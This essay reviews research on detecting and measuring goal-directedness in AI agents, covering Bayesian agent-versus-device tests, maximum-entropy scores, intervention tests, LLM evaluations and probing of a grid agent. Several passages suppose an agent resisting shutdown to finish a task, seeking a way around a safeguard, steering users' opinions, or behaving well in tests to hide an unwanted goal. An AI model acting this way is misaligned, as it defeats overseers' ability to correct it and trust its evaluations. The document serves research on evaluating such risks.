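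Frank was reporting on the first workshop of the Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, a project funded by the Templeton Foundation. The institute's central question is how agency, "the capacity to act on one's own needs and goals", gives rise to intelligence. It aims to clarify concepts such as autonomy and precariousness, build mathematical models of organisational closure and viability, and analyse how agents produce and use semantic information. In describing the project, the institute already assumes that computational systems lack the purposefulness of living things. The models will be more informative if their results can also show that assumption to be wrong.

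### Goals that survival doesn't require

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that a system can competently pursue a goal it doesn't need for survival. People on hunger strike risk their lives for a goal. The grid agent fetched a key and opened a door to reach its square, although staying where it was would not have harmed it. The food-avoiding forager follows its policy until it starves.

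Defenders can reply that the objection depends on confusing whether a system pursues a goal with whether the goal is its own. Shea's view allows a system to pursue a goal that is not its own. The hunger striker is harder to accommodate, because that goal seems to be the person's own even though it works against survival. A defender could say that only a living thing can have goals of its own, but then the need to survive explains who can have such goals, not which goals they have.

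The reply also limits what we can learn about risk from self-maintenance. Whether an agent's goal is its own matters less to the people relying on a safeguard if the agent is looking for a way around it. Soto and Sonnenschein reach a similar conclusion, although they think machines are unlikely to become agents. They think machines could still do great harm, and they hold people responsible for that harm.

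An agent that doesn't need to survive may still resist being switched off. If a user tells it to finish a job by morning, it has to keep running until the job is done. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's point that nearly any goal requires continued existence applies to imposed goals too. An agent that resisted shutdown might have a purpose of its own, or it might just be trying to finish the job. To find out, we could tell it that another agent will complete the work and see whether it still resists.

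### Unity of purpose

A system may be able to pursue a goal without needing to survive, but it probably needs some consistency. An agent that fixes a bug, reintroduces it and fixes it again will make little progress, however clever each step is.

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency often overlook the need for some unity of purpose. If we attribute goals on the basis of behaviour, as Dennett does, we first need to find a fairly coherent pattern in it. But if we look for goals among a system's internal representations, we might find several that work against one another. In Shea's example, a person at a buffet wants both to eat a lot and to impress their friends. They have to weigh these desires in a fairly stable way, or one action will undo another. Shea regards the mechanisms that keep actions consistent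 as a separate dimension of agency, and thinks they matter more as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex.

Decoding a plan from a network therefore doesn't show that the system as a whole has a stable purpose, since it might form a conflicting plan a moment later. Researchers could test for a stable purpose by giving a coding agent two aims, such as fast code and readable code, and presenting the same trade-off at several points in a long task. An agent with a stable purpose should usually make the same choice and leave its earlier work unchanged. Brown and Young's maze agents showed some of this stability in their choices between objects, although reaching an object didn't help them continue to exist.

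## Goal tests run on trained networks

Researchers who test trained networks for goals start from the hypothesis that the system is pursuing something, and check how well that explains its behavior or what happens inside it. They do not start from heat, boundaries or survival. Most of these tests draw more on Dennett's intentional stance than on physics.

### Which explanation predicts the behaviour better?

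We can explain a system's movements by a goal it is heading for, or by a rule that links what it meets to what it does next. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had a computer choose between the two. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually makes the best available move toward it. A device explanation is a table of reactions, such as "when facing a wall, turn right". The computer starts from even odds and applies Bayes' theorem:

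$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{moves}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{moves}\mid\text{device})}$$

In the experiment, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. Under each device hypothesis, a table determines the next move from the last move and the kind of square in front. The scores below are the negative logarithm of the probability each explanation gave to the moves, so lower is better.

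| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats means the agent explanation is more than 900 times as likely as the alternative. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach that few tables of reactions would have got there.

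The method gives a reason not to count a falling stone as an agent. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as short as the rule it follows. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead, and Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. By this test, a system can be an agent without comparing possible futures.

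MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. Suppose that a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability, and turns toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse is an imperfect cheese-seeker, it turns toward the cheese with probability

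$$p_\beta=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ says how reliably it pursues the cheese. This formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy: for a given rate of success, it makes the mouse's behaviour as random as possible in every other respect. We then choose the $\beta$ that predicts the real mouse best. Here it is $\ln 2$, which gives $p_\beta=0.8$. The mouse's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is the average log-probability of its turns under this model, minus the figure for a coin toss:

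$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac12=-0.50+0.69=0.19\text{ nats}$$

A mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, and one that turns at random scores 0. A mouse that turns toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. Ten of its turns provide, on average, about 1.9 nats of evidence, or odds of 7 to 1, that it is responding to the cheese rather than turning at random. A mouse that turns *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, but with a negative $\beta$.

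A marble in a bowl of honey scores 0.69, higher than the mouse, if we treat rolling left or right as its decision and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, since it always "chooses" correctly. The marble qualifies because someone has to choose what counts as a decision before the calculation starts, and because the goal is compared only with random choice. Orseau and colleagues also compare the goal with a mechanical rule.

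Restricting which goals are allowed protects the measure from cases like the twitching creature, whose utility function rewarded it for whatever it did. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the goal can be about the system's own actions, so they recommend goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model by the text it produces would tell us little. An agent that changes files or moves around a map is a better subject.

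"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target square without falling off a cliff. Enlarging the target to several squares lowered the best policy's score, because more policies would have succeeded and success was weaker evidence of trying. The paper also used a neural network to search for whatever goal best predicted the agent's moves. The score for that goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been optimised for.

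They also prove that if an agent's choices affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting a week. But they can't tell from a high score for tomorrow's outcome whether the agent wants that outcome for itself or only as a step toward a later one.

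### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper uses the example of a rock blocking a pipe to show what is missing from tests that look only at what a system does. A rock that happens to be the right size can block the pipe perfectly, but it would not change to fit a wider one.

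The example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves the way it intends three times in four and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Setting off to the right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and setting off to the left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, a cheese-seeking mouse should set off to the left once it has learned about the change. It should also set off to the left if the ice stays as it was but the cheese is usually on the left.

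To test whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square, we can make cheese equally likely wherever the mouse lands, then change the ice again. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will still adjust, but one that wants only cheese has no reason to. So if we can make these changes, the test can identify the goal as well as detect that there is one.

The test can also correct a safety analysis. Some researchers had proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which reflect how recommendations change people. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system could therefore still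 be steering opinions in a goal-directed way.

A thermostat fails the test because it keeps following its old rule when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together pass, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights no longer change.

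If someone swapped the coin-collecting agent's left and right controls after training, it would probably keep pressing the button that used to take it right, and so fail the test. This result is awkward because the agent is a standard example of a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Kenton and colleagues reply that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. That may be true, but we can't predict from the process alone that this agent will run past the coin.

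A language-model agent might pass with its weights frozen, because it can learn from the text it is given. Researchers could tell the grid agent that "up" now moves it down, or let it discover this from the map, and see whether it changes its moves. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. It would be odd to accept this evidence for people but reject it for a model on the grounds that its policy, the rule that turns text into moves, is the same as before and only the text is new.

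*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* also makes adaptation essential. It divides systems into those that react without memory (Class I), those that have memory but follow a fixed rule (Class II), and those whose own outputs change the rule (Class III). Only Class III systems can be agents. In the simplest case,

$$R_t=\mathcal T_t[I_t]+\text{noise},\qquad \mathcal T_{t+1}=\mathcal G(\mathcal T_t,R_t)$$

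where $I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ is the output and $\mathcal T_t$ is the rule that connects them. The paper's worked example of Class III is a simulated electrical component that remembers past voltages and slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. Nobody would say that this component has a goal, and the paper doesn't, since it offers a necessary condition and not a sufficient one.

We can often move a system from one class to another by redescribing it. If we count $\mathcal T_t$ as part of the system's memory, then $\mathcal G$ is a fixed rule for updating that memory, and the system belongs in Class II. A language-model agent, for example, has fixed weights, which suggests Class II. But if $\mathcal T_t$ is the way it responds given the conversation so far, each of its outputs changes $\mathcal T_t$, which suggests Class III. The paper doesn't classify language models. It puts recurrent neural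 networks, which feed their own earlier state back in as input, in Class III, although engineers usually freeze their weights too.

### Ability and effort

When an agent misses its target, it may be unable to do better or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They first test the skills that a task requires one at a time, then estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully. Its goal-directedness is

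$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of its skills}-\text{result of random choices}}$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two average 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough, when that is all it has to do, to build towers averaging 17.3 centimetres, but its towers actually average 16.8. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring ability allows, or $1.8/2.3=0.78$. A model that measures badly can therefore still score 1 if it makes full use of that ability.

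Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, the model had to build such towers while the environment sometimes changed its action or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this, but the model wasn't told the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight.

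Most of the models did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the heights themselves. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 centimetres, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers.

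The scores differed from success rates. No model did the building task with interruptions perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when building a specified tower was the whole task but no better than the others at the larger task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues made a tower collapse and watched how persistently each model rebuilt it. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its skills allowed.

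The stable order suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks, although eight models in one world of blocks is a small sample. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings. A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks goals, because they measure only how strongly it pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures only once may instead be pursuing brevity effectively.

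### Looking inside the grid agent

Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with a search for what their agent believed. They ran GPT-OSS-20B on square grids 7 to 15 squares wide with six wall densities, using ten grids per combination and ten runs per grid. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no extra walls to 66.6% in full mazes. Transposing a grid or swapping the start with the goal made no more difference than rotating or reflecting it, as we would expect if the agent was responding to the task rather than a quirk of the layout.

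The exception was the useless key, which led the agent to take detours. When two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

To find out whether the model's other mistakes came from a poor map or a weak goal, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. On grids 11 squares wide, a small neural network classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded walls were imprecise, but the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids.

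The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and on average 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal but was wrong about where things were.

Some of that agreement is probably luck. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would count as correct moves even on an arbitrary map. With few walls, the decoded map accounted for 82% to 88% of mistakes, which is hard to explain by luck, but in full mazes only 37%. The real map predicted the agent's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map, at about 87%. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real one, but allowing more positions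 also makes more moves count as correct.

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves, and the information that probes could recover changed as it did so.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Before the model reasoned, a probe could also predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe did worse on sequences that long. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's internal values encode from the layout and a rough long-range plan toward the immediate move.

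Arghal and colleagues have weaker evidence that the model uses this information than Bush and colleagues had for the Sokoban network, where changing a few values sent a box by another route. They replaced internal values with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced values in every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

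Xu and Rivera attempted something more general, a classifier that would detect goal-directedness without anyone naming the goal. They reason that a policy needs more foresight when rewards are sparse, meaning that only a few states pay anything. Their score for a policy is a ratio, such as

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{trained on sparse rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{trained on ordinary rewards})}$$

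In toy worlds with ten states, a classifier learned to tell optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, since optimised policies tended to keep moving it to states with more options.

They then trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. For some copies the loss counted every fragment of the text, and for others it counted only one or ten fragments picked at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal values on one set of problems, and it also put them in the right order on another set. It is doubtful that the classifier detects goals. The loss on one randomly chosen fragment equals, on average, the mean loss over all of them, so both kinds of training have the same objective. The classifier may instead be detecting the noisier updates that come from using a single fragment.

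In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no common pattern for a probe to find. This is a good argument against a universal goal detector, but a weaker one against the probes in the Sokoban network and the grid agent, which each read the activity of one network and don't have to work on any other.

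### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard think better probes would not solve the underlying problem. In their view, a test of goal-directedness can only show how well a system fits the formal model someone has chosen for it, so it can't measure the system objectively.

Goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or something yellow. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another detail and get a slightly different goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far.

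Goals that a system can't reach, or can't avoid reaching, cause another difficulty. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches desperately gets the same score as one that wanders. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. A mouse that wanted to end up there would be indistinguishable from one that didn't care. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a score of zero means a lack of evidence and not necessarily a lack of a goal. But then a low score doesn't rule out that a system is goal-directed.

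The formal models also become unwieldy when there are several agents. Suppose two mice are racing for the same cheese, and the first sees the second turn away. The second may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To choose its next move, the first mouse has to guess what the second intends, which depends on what the second expects of the first. Researchers can make the problem solvable by assuming the mice cooperate or compete in some standard way, but the calculation still grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same difficulty arises with software agents, which increasingly work in teams.

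Some designers of the tests accept part of this argument. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues note that if a modeller leaves the cheese out of the description, their procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on the observer's frame of reference. One objection, raised in the proposal about three classes of information processing, is that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not to the system.

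The dependence is real, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Choosing which two towns to measure between doesn't determine the distance. Similarly, someone has to decide to ask about cheese, but whether "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's next turn better than "it reacts to walls" is a fact about the mouse. The problem of specific goals is also manageable in many cases. Whether the mouse wants cheese or just fat matters if someone is going to put out butter, and putting out butter would show which it wants. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful heuristics, as long as researchers use them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. They would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

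### How far such a measure can predict

Changing the set of hypotheses can reverse a verdict. In another of Orseau and colleagues' experiments, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. When the researchers assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and the device explanation 64.5 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. When they allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, the agent explanation scored 30.3, so the same moves looked like an agent's. The new hypotheses predicted those moves far better than either of the old explanations, so the reversal wasn't arbitrary.

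The formula can also give a high probability to an explanation that predicts poorly. It gives a 92% probability that the triangle that moved at random is a device. But assigning each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score $100\ln 4=138.6$, where lower is better, compared with 141.6 for the device explanation and 144.1 for the agent explanation. The 92% means only that the device explanation was slightly less bad than the agent explanation. A researcher should therefore also check that the winning hypothesis predicts well by some outside standard.

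The goal we attribute to a network should also predict its behaviour in situations we didn't use to choose that goal. Consider a simplified coin game in which the agent only moves left or right. In training, the coin and the wall are both to the right, so an agent that always goes right scores the full 0.69 nats for either goal. If we then put the coin on the left half the time, the agent's score for the coin drops to 0, because it moves toward the coin no more often than chance, while its score for the wall stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on which situations are sampled. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

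A measure that is relative to a set of hypotheses can still make testable predictions. For example, Brown and Young's scores for objects predicted nearly 90% of the choices held back from the fit. But the mazes were all of one type, and the objects and the range of possible preferences were known in advance. A language-model agent's true goal may be one that nobody has listed. Some of the situations that matter most, such as a chance to disable a safeguard on a real system, are too dangerous to stage. An agent with a goal its developers would not want might also behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

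Even when we know an agent's goal, there are further limits on what we can infer from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves bounds on these inferences when the agent's internal model of the world may differ from the real one, or when its circumstances change. One step in the proof constructs a model of the world that matches everything observed but, where the observations give no information, assigns the worst outcome to one action and the best to the other.

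A medical example shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose we know that an agent wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned from records in which 60% of patients took drug A, and 90% of those recovered. The other 40% took drug B, and half of those recovered. The agent must choose one drug for everyone. Drug A had the higher recovery rate, but the agent may believe that doctors gave it to patients who were less ill.

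In the records, 54% of all patients took A and recovered, but there is no data on how the 40% who took B would have done on A, or how the others would have done on B. An agent that accepts the records could therefore believe that A would cure anywhere from 54% to 94% of patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. The difference could be as much as 74 percentage points in A's favour or 26 in B's. We can't say which drug the agent will choose, even though we know exactly what it wants and everything it has seen. To narrow the range, we would have to find out what it believes about the patients, by asking it, running further experiments or decoding its beliefs as Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the map.
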